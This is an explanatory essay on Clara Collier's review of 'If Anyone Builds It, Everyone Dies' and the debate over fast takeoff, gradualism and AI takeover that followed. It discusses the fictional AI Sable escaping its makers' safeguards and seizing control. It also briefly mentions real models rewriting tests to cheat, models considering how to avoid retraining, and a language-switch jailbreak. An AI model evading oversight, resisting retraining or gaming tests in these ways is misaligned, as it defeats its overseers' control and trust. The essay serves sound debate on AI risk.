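# Clara Collier's Asterisk review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the dispute it prompted

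## What does the book argue, and what did Collier say was wrong with it?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Little, Brown and Company, September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence (also ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI that exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop attempts to build one anywhere in the world. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads as president.

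Clara Collier reviewed the book in Asterisk Magazine the same month. She says she worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she found the book's arguments weak. Several writers, some of them at MIRI, answered that she had misread the book, and she replied to them.

### The authors and MIRI

Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* that he originally aimed to build a superintelligence. He soon came to think the project was dangerous and shifted the organisation's focus to the risks. Soares joined in 2014 and became executive director a year later.

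According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2025), the institute mainly did technical research until about 2022 on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. The core of that problem is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI then shifted to warning about the danger. Yudkowsky had marked the change of mood in April 2022 with a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment. Jakub Kraus (2025) opens his review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, with that post.

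The book was the centre of MIRI's work in 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. It has a long online supplement. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the supplement is for particular questions and that the book covers the whole core argument by itself.

### The book's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI, the default outcome is that everyone dies. They add that people can still prevent this by not building it.

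The book begins by claiming that superintelligence is possible and that somebody will eventually make it. No law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, and the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. Some AI companies have said outright that superintelligence is their goal, and they stand to profit from it. AI may also speed up AI research. Peter Wildeford's point-by-point outline of the book includes its examples from games: chess and Go programs matched the best humans and then surpassed them. The authors give no date for superintelligence, and they avoid the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because people disagree about what it means. Collier and others in the dispute use it to mean, roughly, an AI as capable as a person across most mental tasks.

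The book defines "superintelligence" by mental ability. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book's release, instead defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's definition therefore includes the power to kill everyone, which the authors have to argue for in the book.

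The book's next claim is that AIs are "grown, not crafted". To make a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run a fairly simple optimisation procedure over trillions of words, which adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. They don't write its behaviour line by line. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, but nobody can tell what that will be by reading them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

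They argue that this kind of training produces goals nobody chose. They say a system has a goal if it behaves as if it wants something, as the chess program Stockfish does when it defends its pieces and sets traps to win. In their view, a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will acquire such goals, because having goals helps it complete those tasks. These goals may differ from what the training rewarded. Natural selection favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, but it produced humans who crave ice cream. Developers who reward helpful and honest behaviour may likewise get a machine that behaves well in training but pursues something strange once it has new options.

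Almost any such goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, because it can better achieve the goal if it keeps running and controls more resources. Humans use resources and might switch the AI off, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people without malice, as a side effect or a precaution. They think humanity would lose the fight as surely as cavalry from 1825 would lose to a modern army. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers and takes over the world.

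The book argues that developers could not correct their mistakes as they go, because they would get no second attempt after the first misaligned AI able to take over the world. Engineers normally learn from failures, but this one would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching space probes, which nobody can repair once they are far from Earth; to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can speed up faster than operators can respond; and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for any gap. They conclude that humanity's present knowledge and skill are nowhere near enough.

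Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want development stopped everywhere, through an international treaty that bans research leading towards superintelligence and monitors powerful AI hardware. In the book, they propose a legal limit of eight GPUs as powerful as the best ones of 2024, which anyone could exceed only under international monitoring (GPUs are the chips on which companies train AI models). Leading training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands. The draft treaty doubles the limit to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to a new international agency, and training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be banned unless the agency's council voted for an exception. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller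 proposal, followed in November 2025. Its introduction also includes the question of what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent.

Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*), thought it assumes two more premises throughout with hardly any argument. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that only answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, because there have been plenty already.

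### Collier's review

Collier grants that the book was not written for people like her, who have already read a great deal about AI safety. She finds it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent. She thinks its biggest weakness is that both authors are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they do not revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in.

To explain those beliefs, she retells the story that Yudkowsky set out online, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In the story, an AI becomes better than humans at AI research and improves itself, which makes it better still at research. This loop speeds up until a single AI exceeds all of humanity combined, which is called the intelligence explosion, or FOOM. The process warps whatever values the programmers gave the AI beyond recognition, and keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to satisfy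 what remains. Collier says that roughly the first two thirds of the book tell the same story.

AI safety research has meanwhile grown into a field of its own, and Collier reports that most of it disagrees with MIRI on important points. Many researchers expect AIs to match or exceed humans soon and think they could take over the world. Far fewer expect a single AI to suddenly gain the power to defeat everyone. Even AI 2027, a forecast scenario she calls relatively extreme, has several competing AIs becoming more capable and more power-seeking over years, which gives people many chances to catch them. She describes MIRI as increasingly isolated. Its people think the rest of the field is in denial, while more mainstream safety organisations think MIRI rejects useful work in favour of policies that no government could carry out and that would wreck the world economy.

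The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book, though they were much less certain than its authors about the main premise. Collier responds to this attitude that "details matter", because mildly different stories of how AI takes over lead to quite different research and laws. She argues that the GPU limit follows from a particular set of beliefs: that the danger will come from one superintelligence, that other systems will be unable to monitor or counter it, and that its ability to rewrite its own code will make the amount of hardware it has largely irrelevant. She says the authors "largely breeze past" these points.

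Her longest complaint is about fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from below human ability to far above it, whatever the cause. (The first published version of the review referred to an intelligence explosion here.) Collier thinks the one-chance argument depends on it. In her view, humanity has only one attempt only if the AIs that come before the dangerous one are too different from it for people to learn anything useful from them. This assumes a discontinuity, a large gap in ability or behaviour between one system and its predecessors. Most people in the field expect enough continuity for present work to carry over. Collier writes that if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." This hope is usually called gradualism, the idea that AI will improve in steps small enough for people to learn from each how to handle the next. Yudkowsky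 and Soares liken such optimists to alchemists with grand theories about turning lead into gold. Collier answers that the two sides differ over specific empirical beliefs, not over how much they respect the problem.

Yet she says the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and no defence, which she thinks it needs. AI has improved quickly but fairly predictably, following scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has already spent a good while there. After an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but she kept the criticism.

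She then turns to how the book uses present-day AI. The technology has changed completely since 2008, when Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded systems and doubted neural networks, but his conclusions have not changed. The book presents the fact that AIs are grown as a reason to expect alien values, but Collier points out that he also expected them in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. She thinks growing AIs might even help, since today's models learn from human writing. She also objects that the book cites "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, without mentioning how rare such open hostility has become. Later, as she reads it, the book treats research on current systems as useless for the future. That is hard to reconcile with its forecast, because the best evidence that extremely advanced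 AI is coming is the AI that already exists.

Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Her other example is chapter five, where Yudkowsky and Soares present it as obvious that an AI with alien purposes would not keep humans around, and then answer some objections: humans might be useful to the AI, or good trading partners, or good pets; it might prefer some other variant of humans; it might not care enough to kill anyone. Collier thinks some of the answers are good, but it bothers her that people had already made every one of these objections, and Yudkowsky and Soares's side had answered them, by 2008. She calls the book "a regression", and advises anyone who wants to know why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die to read his old blog posts, which she disagrees with but finds consistent.

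### Collier's own position

Readers had trouble telling from the review what Collier believed, and she later said this was probably a rhetorical mistake on her part. She explained her position in a comment under Max Harms's rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). She would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, but she rejects the claim that "we will all definitely die" and that nothing anyone now plans to do can work.

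Collier says there is a pretty strong argument that people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual, and that the book does not deal with it adequately. She added that even if she agreed with all of the book's conclusions, she would not think it made a strong case for them. She thinks the difference between certain and possible doom matters in practice, because if doom is certain, the only option is to make sure that nobody builds superhuman AI, but if it is merely possible, people "have to start doing risk analyses".

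In the same comment, Collier withdrew part of her wording, saying she should have been more careful where she had written about FOOM. She still maintained that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

### Chronology

- September 2025: the book and the Asterisk review appear.
- 18 September 2025: Vaniver (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a link post on the group blog LessWrong, brings the review to that site's readers and begins a discussion of it in the comments.
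- By 22 September 2025: Harms, who works at MIRI, publishes his rebuttal on LessWrong. Collier replies in the comments, and a long exchange about Sable follows.
- 23 September 2025: Mowshowitz publishes *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a round-up in which he calls Collier's review "very disappointing" and points readers to Harms.
- December 2025: on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a commenter called Yarrow quotes the review at length under MIRI's fundraising post. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answers that the choice between deep learning and older approaches was never crucial to Yudkowsky's view, and that Collier got basic facts about the book wrong.

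## Did the review describe the book fairly?

The sentence that drew the most complaints is no longer in the review. In the version Asterisk first published, Collier wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they expect an intelligence explosion, which she called "utterly baffling, as it's load-bearing for everything that follows." The original passage is quoted in a comment by Vaniver under the LessWrong link post and in Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the version now online, Collier makes this criticism about fast takeoff instead.

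| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| What the book leaves undefended | An intelligence explosion | Fast takeoff |
| What depends on it | "everything that follows" | The claims that doom is certain and that attempts to prevent it must fail |
| What the one-chance argument assumes | Today's AIs are so unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" that present work is irrelevant | Today's AIs are so unlike superintelligence that studying them "can't teach us anything" |
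| Yudkowsky's objection | Absent | Collier records it and disagrees |

The new wording makes a weaker claim. An intelligence explosion is only one route to fast takeoff, and a reader can check whether the book's argument uses it. Collier's argument also depends less on fast takeoff than it did on the explosion. A reader could accept the current version and still think the book makes a reasonable case for a serious risk of extinction.

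Clara Collier explained her first wording in her reply to Harms. She had written several drafts that tried to separate FOOM, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, and then "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate." She stood by her narrower claim that the story needs a radical discontinuity. She accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have told a story that doesn't need one, but she thinks they are wrong.

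### Self-improvement and the number of AIs

A lot of evidence goes against the first wording. Under the link post, Garrett Baker quoted a passage from the book's online supplement in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to their argument. A threshold here is a level of ability past which progress suddenly speeds up. They think it "decently likely" that some AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent at unprecedented speed. But their argument only requires AIs to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, quickly or slowly.

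Thresholds affect how soon people need to react. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the journey. Anyone who waited until the halfway point to pay attention would have had almost no time left.

The story of Sable fits what the supplement says. Vaniver notes that on page 135, Sable considers an explosive round of self-improvement but decides it can't risk one yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Sable has the same difficulty as its makers, since a smarter version might not share its goals. Harms says that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable already controls the planet, and that the authors plotted it this way on purpose to show that their argument works without one.

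Vaniver also suggests why the idea has become less important to them. Twenty years ago, anyone predicting superhuman AI had to assume a great deal of further progress, but much less is needed now.

Harms went through Peter Wildeford's outline of the book to see which points depend on an intelligence explosion. He thinks the first four, which run from the possibility of superintelligence to AIs' reasons for seeking power, don't. He guessed that Collier had in mind the fifth, that humanity gets only one chance. There is a real dispute about whether that point depends on speed, but even if Collier is right that it does, she was wrong to say that "everything that follows" depends on an explosion.

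The first version of Collier's review gave the continuous progress of neural networks as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. Harms and Mowshowitz also objected to this reasoning, because a smooth trend can lead to an explosion. AI 2027, for example, extends a course of AI development that it treats as predictable, and its scenario ends with AIs improving themselves until they kill everyone.

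Collier has not corrected her claim that the limit on chips rests partly on a belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligence. The book says "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough", and that its story could have had thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. The supplement says it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. Collier had some basis for her claim, since Harms thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is that a very fast takeoff would let the first AI seize everything, but the book's argument doesn't rely on that guess. Mowshowitz thinks several AIs of similar power would make things worse, because competition leaves developers less margin for error and less to spend on safety.

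### The dispute over Sable

Collier's narrower claim depends on how different Sable is from the AIs before it. In the story, a company called Galvanic sets Sable to think about hard problems overnight. Galvanic's safeguards have worked on earlier models, but Sable finds a way around them that night. Collier wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight with the completely novel ability and desire" to escape and carry out a plan to take over the world.

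One commenter answered that Sable approaches problems as it always did, by trying things until something works, but now has more capacity to do so and a few general upgrades from its engineers. The commenter saw the same tendency in real models that had rewritten tests to cheat at coding tasks.

Collier replied by quoting a line from the book, "A new sort of mind begins to think", and listing what changes that night. Sable realises for the first time that it wants new skills and can adjust its own weights to get them. It sees that it can successfully plan a way past its training against breaking out of the data centre. It develops "neuralese", a way of reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. She wrote that all this comes from one breakthrough, a technique called parallel scaling.

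Another commenter thought it plausible that every sentence in this list was false, and went through them with quotations from the book.

Collier was plainly wrong about neuralese. Galvanic's engineers built Sable to reason in neuralese before the night in question, because AI companies had found that models can do more when they don't have to think in words. She conceded this: "I should have been more specific here, that's on me." She was also wrong to mention only one breakthrough, because the story has three. Her critic compared them to the advances between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which the critic also counted as roughly three: external tool use, training to reason on a private scratchpad, and large amounts of AI-written training data. The critic expected real progress to be a bit more continuous than the story's, but thought the story only moderately strange given current trends.

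The critic's objection about Sable's new desires was weaker. The book says Sable's thoughts are "Not really" unprecedented, because models as far back as 2024 had thought about how to avoid retraining. This counts against Collier's phrase "completely novel". But wanting to avoid retraining is different from deliberately editing oneself during training to become a better reasoner. Collier, who seems to have posted as suspected_spinozist, pointed out that no earlier AI in the book does the latter. The critic then agreed that succeeding at this was a new ability, "in some sense discontinuous" with what earlier systems could do. The critic also downgraded the objection about the successful plan to a borderline one. Any story in which an AI escapes has to include a first plan that works, however smooth the progress before it.

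Another commenter thought Collier had the facts about neuralese wrong but that a corrected version would support her argument just as well. On page 123, Sable has accumulated so many thoughts about how to think that it has something like a new language. The book compares the change to the difference between scientific language and folk theory. Sable becomes more capable, and at the same time an alarm that should have gone off doesn't. The story therefore includes a sudden jump in ability that breaks the company's oversight, which a more continuous story might not have had.

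This seems to be the best form of her complaint, and it has some support from people who adapted the story for video. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the new way of thinking among the things they changed, for simplicity and for similarity to current AIs.

The commenter who repaired the argument still thought Yudkowsky and Soares could answer it, because oversight can fail without a jump in ability. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitoring without making it smarter. Or the company might loosen its guardrails as a test, and Sable might behave well until the change became permanent. Small shifts in meaning could also defeat oversight. A humourless overseer might control an earnest model but misunderstand it once it learns sarcasm.

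In the comment where she listed what changes overnight, Collier also asked why lessons from current models wouldn't help to contain Sable if its behaviour is only a stronger version of theirs. Her critic pointed to the book's real examples of safeguards that failed to carry over. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. The critic summed up the argument by saying that the long record of such surprises gives no reason to expect better next time.

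Collier found this more compelling than what she read in the book. There, she said, Galvanic's earlier successes make it complacent, and the authors keep calling its safeguards "clever tricks" and "shallow" while calling the AI's capabilities "deep", so of course the safeguards lose. She called this "a decision about how to use adjectives", and asked how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one. She also asked why all the copies of Sable should stay perfectly aligned with each other throughout the takeover. The critic agreed with her that, according to the book, every safeguard fails at some level of intelligence, but said the chapter before the story argues for this at length.

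By the end, the two sides disagreed less about what happens in the story than about whether Yudkowsky and Soares had justified it. Collier had made real mistakes in describing the story, but they didn't undermine her claim that it contains a sharp break. That doesn't show that the book's argument needs such a break, since Yudkowsky and Soares could have told a different story.

### Smaller corrections

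The review mentions that the takeover scenario includes "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" as an example of something implausible. Harms answered that no nanotechnology appears until the AI has full control of the planet. Collier's sentence is literally true, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the machines help the AI take over.

She also wrote that the authors think an AI's ability to improve its own code will make the amount of hardware it has largely irrelevant. Harms had never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest this, and asked for a source. Taken literally, the claim is odd, since a limit on chips would be pointless if chips hardly mattered. She may have meant that better algorithms could make even a small cluster dangerous, which would explain a limit as low as eight GPUs. Harms agrees that Yudkowsky worries about better algorithms,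 but says the book's argument doesn't depend on them.

Collier makes a more serious error when she writes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe studying current AIs "can teach us anything at all". Harms pointed out that the book is full of examples from current systems and calls interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside AIs, "heroes". He thinks Yudkowsky considers present work *insufficient*. Vaniver was kinder to Collier and thought "irrelevant", her word in the first version of the review, was probably right, though "insufficient" might be clearer. In the paragraph that praises these researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares add that seeing an AI's bad thoughts doesn't tell anyone how to build an AI without them.

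Collier described the book's case better in the comments, where she said it was that even alignment methods developed later will fall short, "because the problem is just too hard". The review would have been fairer if it had included this.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimistic AI researchers to alchemists. In a footnote, Collier objects that real alchemical texts are painfully specific and read like lab notes. Harms thought the comparison was about hubris, since alchemists knew particular processes but not the general principles behind them. Collier replied that alchemists were often also the natural scientists of their day, including Isaac Newton, and were no more arrogant than their colleagues. Her reading of the passage is better, because it is about what alchemists "sounded like", but this point doesn't affect the rest of the dispute.

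Collier also wrote that the book's subtext, "occasionally rising to text", is that Yudkowsky thinks most other safety researchers are idiots. Mowshowitz strongly rejected this. Harms said that the book's authors have repeatedly praised people in the field, but agreed that MIRI can be abrasive in dismissing other people's hopes.

### Verdicts on the review

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz wrote that Collier's review disappointed him mainly because the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom", or on there being only one AI. Reading her therefore felt like "arguing with a phantom". He thought that Collier, who had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to update, had herself failed to update on what they now say. He reported that Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, considered hers one of the lowest-quality reviews of the book, but didn't give Bensinger's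 reasons. Mowshowitz disagreed because he had seen worse reviews, though from outlets where he expected them. This one let him down because Asterisk's standards are usually high.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, told Collier that she hadn't passed the authors' "ITT". A critic passes this ideological Turing test by stating a view so well that its holders would take the critic for one of them. But Ladish thought she was close to a good criticism. He thinks Yudkowsky's prediction about the village idiot and Einstein was quite wrong, and that AIs that aren't yet strongly superhuman might therefore help with alignment research.

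Wildeford agreed that the focus on FOOM "felt like a large distraction and missed the point of the book." His opinion carries some weight coming from someone who finds the book's central claims overconfident and describes himself as very optimistic about AGI.

The writer Aella complained about the reviews in general. She imagined a man who writes a book to warn the public about an asteroid, while his fellow scientists publish essays saying that the book isn't very good and that the asteroid is 20 percent slower than he claims. She wanted more reviewers to begin by saying that they too are very worried. Collier does say so, but only in a parenthesis several paragraphs in. The comparison is unfair to Collier in one respect, because Aella's scientists accept the asteroid's path and quibble about its speed, while Collier doubts that the disaster the book predicts is certain.

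Sabien made the harshest charge in December, in the EA Forum thread about MIRI's fundraiser, saying that Collier's review didn't convincingly show that she had read the book, because it got very basic facts wrong. Sabien was replying to Yarrow Bouchard, who had quoted the review there and defended it against Harms's rebuttal, saying that Harms hadn't shown that he understood Collier's point. Sabien asked Bouchard to hold both writers to the same standard. Sabien's one detailed example was Collier's suggestion that training on human writing might count against the book's argument, which Sabien said the book and its supplement had already answered. But that is a complaint about an argument, and poor evidence that she hadn't read the book. Her review discusses several chapters in detail, and she cites a page number in the Sable exchange.

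Collier defended her review by saying that many of her critics know MIRI's arguments very well and sympathise with them. She thought they were supplying the strongest and most complete version of the case, when she had reviewed "the text we actually have in front of us." This is a fair answer to some of their criticisms, since the clearest statement that speed doesn't matter is in the online supplement, and the comparison with GPT-5 came from a commenter. But Sable's decision on page 135, the engineers who built its neuralese and the passage about thousands of AIs are all in the book.

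## If AI improves gradually, is extinction still nearly certain?

In her reply to Harms, Clara Collier guessed that they mainly disagree about whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Her review had said that it does. If each AI is only somewhat more capable than the one before, people will run into problems while the AIs are still too weak to do irreparable harm. What they learn from fixing one system will help with the next, so failure would be possible but not certain.

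Harms wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that this step confused him, and he tried to build the best version of it. He imagined a role-playing game in which the player fights weak enemies to gain skill before meeting the boss. Similarly, developers would often fail to align weaker AIs, but those failures would teach them enough to succeed whenever failure would be catastrophic. He saw some truth in this and thought the practice period should ideally be very long. But he considered the early fights attempts at related, probably easier goals, rather than extra attempts at beating the boss.

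Harms offered his own comparison, an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one real attempt to deflect it. Engineers' experience with spacecraft is useful, but they still get only one try because a miss kills everyone. For Harms, the number of attempts depends on the consequences of failure, not on how much people learned beforehand. Collier's review had linked the two, saying that the one-chance argument assumes nobody can learn about superintelligence from today's AIs.

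Harms is right about this, but the asteroid example also shows that having only one attempt doesn't make failure nearly certain, since engineers who know their spacecraft well might hit the target. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that the practice won't be good enough.

Harms gave one reason why studying weaker AIs might not prepare developers for stronger ones. An AI too weak to take over the world gains nothing by planning to, so it may never show the behaviour that developers most need to study. The first AI that could succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. Harms said this was hard to judge and that his argument didn't depend on it.

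A commenter under Harms's post quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims: that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. Yudkowsky's defenders say he never held the second, only that people can't learn *enough*. The dispute is then about how much people can learn, and it is hard to be nearly certain of the answer in either direction.

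The same commenter quoted the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks the book skips the most important period, when AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MacAskill pictures humans aligning an AI slightly below human level, then working with that AI to align the next, more capable one, and so on. Each step needs only a small advance, and the labour available for alignment grows along the way.

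Another commenter expected human control at the top of such a staircase to disappear eventually, as it did in chess, where a human working with a program now makes more mistakes than the program alone. The commenter thought a gradual approach would probably work if its supporters took seriously the engineering problems that the book illustrates with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. They complained that people mostly use gradualism as a reason not to face these problems.

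### Will there be a decisive AI?

Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier replied that he had assumed his conclusion in this definition. Such a system can obviously take over the world, but she doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could.

She thinks taking over the world involves many problems that intelligence alone may not solve. Biological manufacturing plays a large part in the book's scenario, but the biologists she spoke to were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do such work without many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. Simulations might not be accurate enough, and the necessary data might not exist. She suspects that persuasion and prediction have similar limits.

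Collier also called takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world it faces. There may be a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. She prefers the forecast AI 2027 for this reason. Humanity loses in it too, but because people make mistakes that are plausible but not inevitable.

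These are good reasons to doubt that takeover would be quick or easy, but weaker reasons to think it would never happen, since slow experiments delay an AI without necessarily stopping it. Harms didn't argue the point, but replied that the two of them clearly pictured takeover very differently and that their most fruitful disagreements were probably there.

Matthew Barnett, in the same comments, denied that there will be any single "it" to align. He expects successive waves of AIs to take on more control over the world, with no sharp line between those that could seize it and those that couldn't. He compared this to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else in every relevant way, but they would gain wealth and office gradually, and nobody would ever create "the superhuman" who then conquers the world. In a transition like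 that, developers could release imperfect AIs, watch how they fail and correct the next version, as they did after Sydney.

Another commenter answered that the one-chance argument requires only a "sufficiently critical try", whatever the kind of machine or its exact level of ability. Such a try is an AI powerful enough that people lose control of the world if they have failed to align it. Barnett could reject that premise by saying that checks and balances will always be strong enough to contain a failure. Or he could accept it and say that by then, with help from earlier AIs and better institutions, getting it right the first time will no longer be an absurd hope. The commenter thought Barnett was rejecting the premise.

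A third participant thought Barnett was wrong about where the danger lay, because the point of no return may come long before any AI openly takes power. In a gradual transition, there would be no clear warning when it passed. If people hand over control in small steps, each of which makes commercial sense, they may find at some stage that they can't take it back. Gradual progress wouldn't help much then, because people would be losing control gradually too.

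The book's case therefore needs two premises at this stage. Some AI must eventually be powerful enough that nobody could contain it if it were misaligned, and developers must still be unable to align it when they build it. Neither premise requires AI to improve quickly. Collier has the easier task, because she is arguing against near-certainty and only has to make one premise doubtful. Barnett needs failures to stay containable however powerful AI becomes, which is also a strong claim.

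Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, questioned the premise about alignment in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review that Collier said had helped her. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But by the time someone builds one, powerful AIs may have been in use for years, and researchers may have far more experience with AIs that do harmful things nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that these changes not affect the outcome, and Shlegeris found almost no defense of that in the book. He thinks the years before superintelligence offer many chances to reduce the risk.

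One reader replied that Shlegeris was hoping to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI assistance. The reader considered this only "moderately crazy", but thought people should be very worried about any plan that relied on it. Two others, who argued over the details, both put the chance that a leading developer would have more than a year to spend on safety at around 25 percent. The more hopeful of them guessed that if developers spent only an extra 5 percent of their effort on well-chosen alignment work, the chance of a misaligned AI taking over might be about 50 percent. That risk is still high, though far lower than the book claims.

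### Confidence without proof

After Collier's reply, Harms conceded that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that people will die if they build superintelligence. He said he would be surprised if someone who started the book without Yudkowsky's level of confidence finished it with that confidence. He also declined to defend the book by saying that it only predicts death given *present* alignment techniques, because what matters is how good the techniques are when someone builds a superintelligence. Although it might be easy to foresee that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would crush humanity, nobody can easily foresee the state of alignment science when that AI is switched on.

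Harms suggested that Collier had criticized the book for not being a watertight proof, which he had never expected it to be. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares were making a fairly obvious judgment that surprising new information could still overturn. Their online supplement supports this reading. *The title is reasonable* (2025), Raymond Arnold's defense of the book, quotes a passage from the supplement in which they say that the title doesn't express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend, but they don't consider that a reason to drink. Arnold thinks the title is probably true, though he is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

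The comparison with poison is more helpful on tone than on evidence. People know what poison does because it has killed many people, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Collier also did more than ask for a proof. She told Harms that the authors' confidence comes from a very specific set of beliefs about how the future will go, that this confidence should fall if any one of those beliefs is wrong, and that the book doesn't clearly state or defend them.

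Suppose, for illustration, that extinction follows only if four independent premises are all true, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be almost 99 percent sure of each premise.

Suppose instead that there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 60 percent chance, and that any one of them is enough. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three, which has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, chance of happening. The chance of disaster is therefore about 94 percent, much higher than the chance of any single route.

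The dispute is partly over which of these structures fits the book. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose review Mowshowitz discusses in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the book's scenarios require a series of improbable events. The AI has to build biological weapons, blackmail people successfully and escape the authorities' notice, and all of these happening together is unlikely. A blogger called Nostream estimated the risk at 10 to 20 percent, arguing that it drops substantially if any one of several objections to the book is right.

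Mowshowitz answered Marcus that the AI in the story doesn't need every step to succeed. It tries several things at once, keeps backup plans and expects many of its moves to fail. Arnold similarly argues that a reader who rejects one of the book's arguments still has others to deal with. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep humans as pets, but they add that people keep dogs rather than wolves, so an AI that did keep humans might change them about as much as breeding changed wolves.

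They are right about the tactics of a takeover, which look like several routes to the same end. The larger argument looks more like a chain, because the AI has to be misaligned, it has to be able to win, and people have to fail to prevent or correct this in time. Having many ways to win matters only if the AI is misaligned. The links are probably not independent, though. If one underlying fact made all four premises in the example true or false together, the chance that they all hold would rise from 66 percent to 90. But if one fact decided all three routes, the chance of disaster would fall from 94 percent to 60.

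### Is progress still steady?

Collier is hopeful partly because of how AI has progressed over the last few years. Her best example against Yudkowsky was his old prediction that AI would pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He has since agreed that he was wrong about how long this would take. But his original comparison was also about how much room there is above Einstein, and slow progress between the two levels isn't evidence about that.

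Mowshowitz agreed with Ladish that the extra time, in which AIs might help with alignment research, is a major source of hope. He still thought Yudkowsky more right than wrong, because AI will probably spend years in the range, not decades. He wrote that even months could do a lot of good if people used them well. But he also thought that so-called "slow" progress is fast enough to leave only one real chance, and that the world is ignoring the many clear warnings that come before it.

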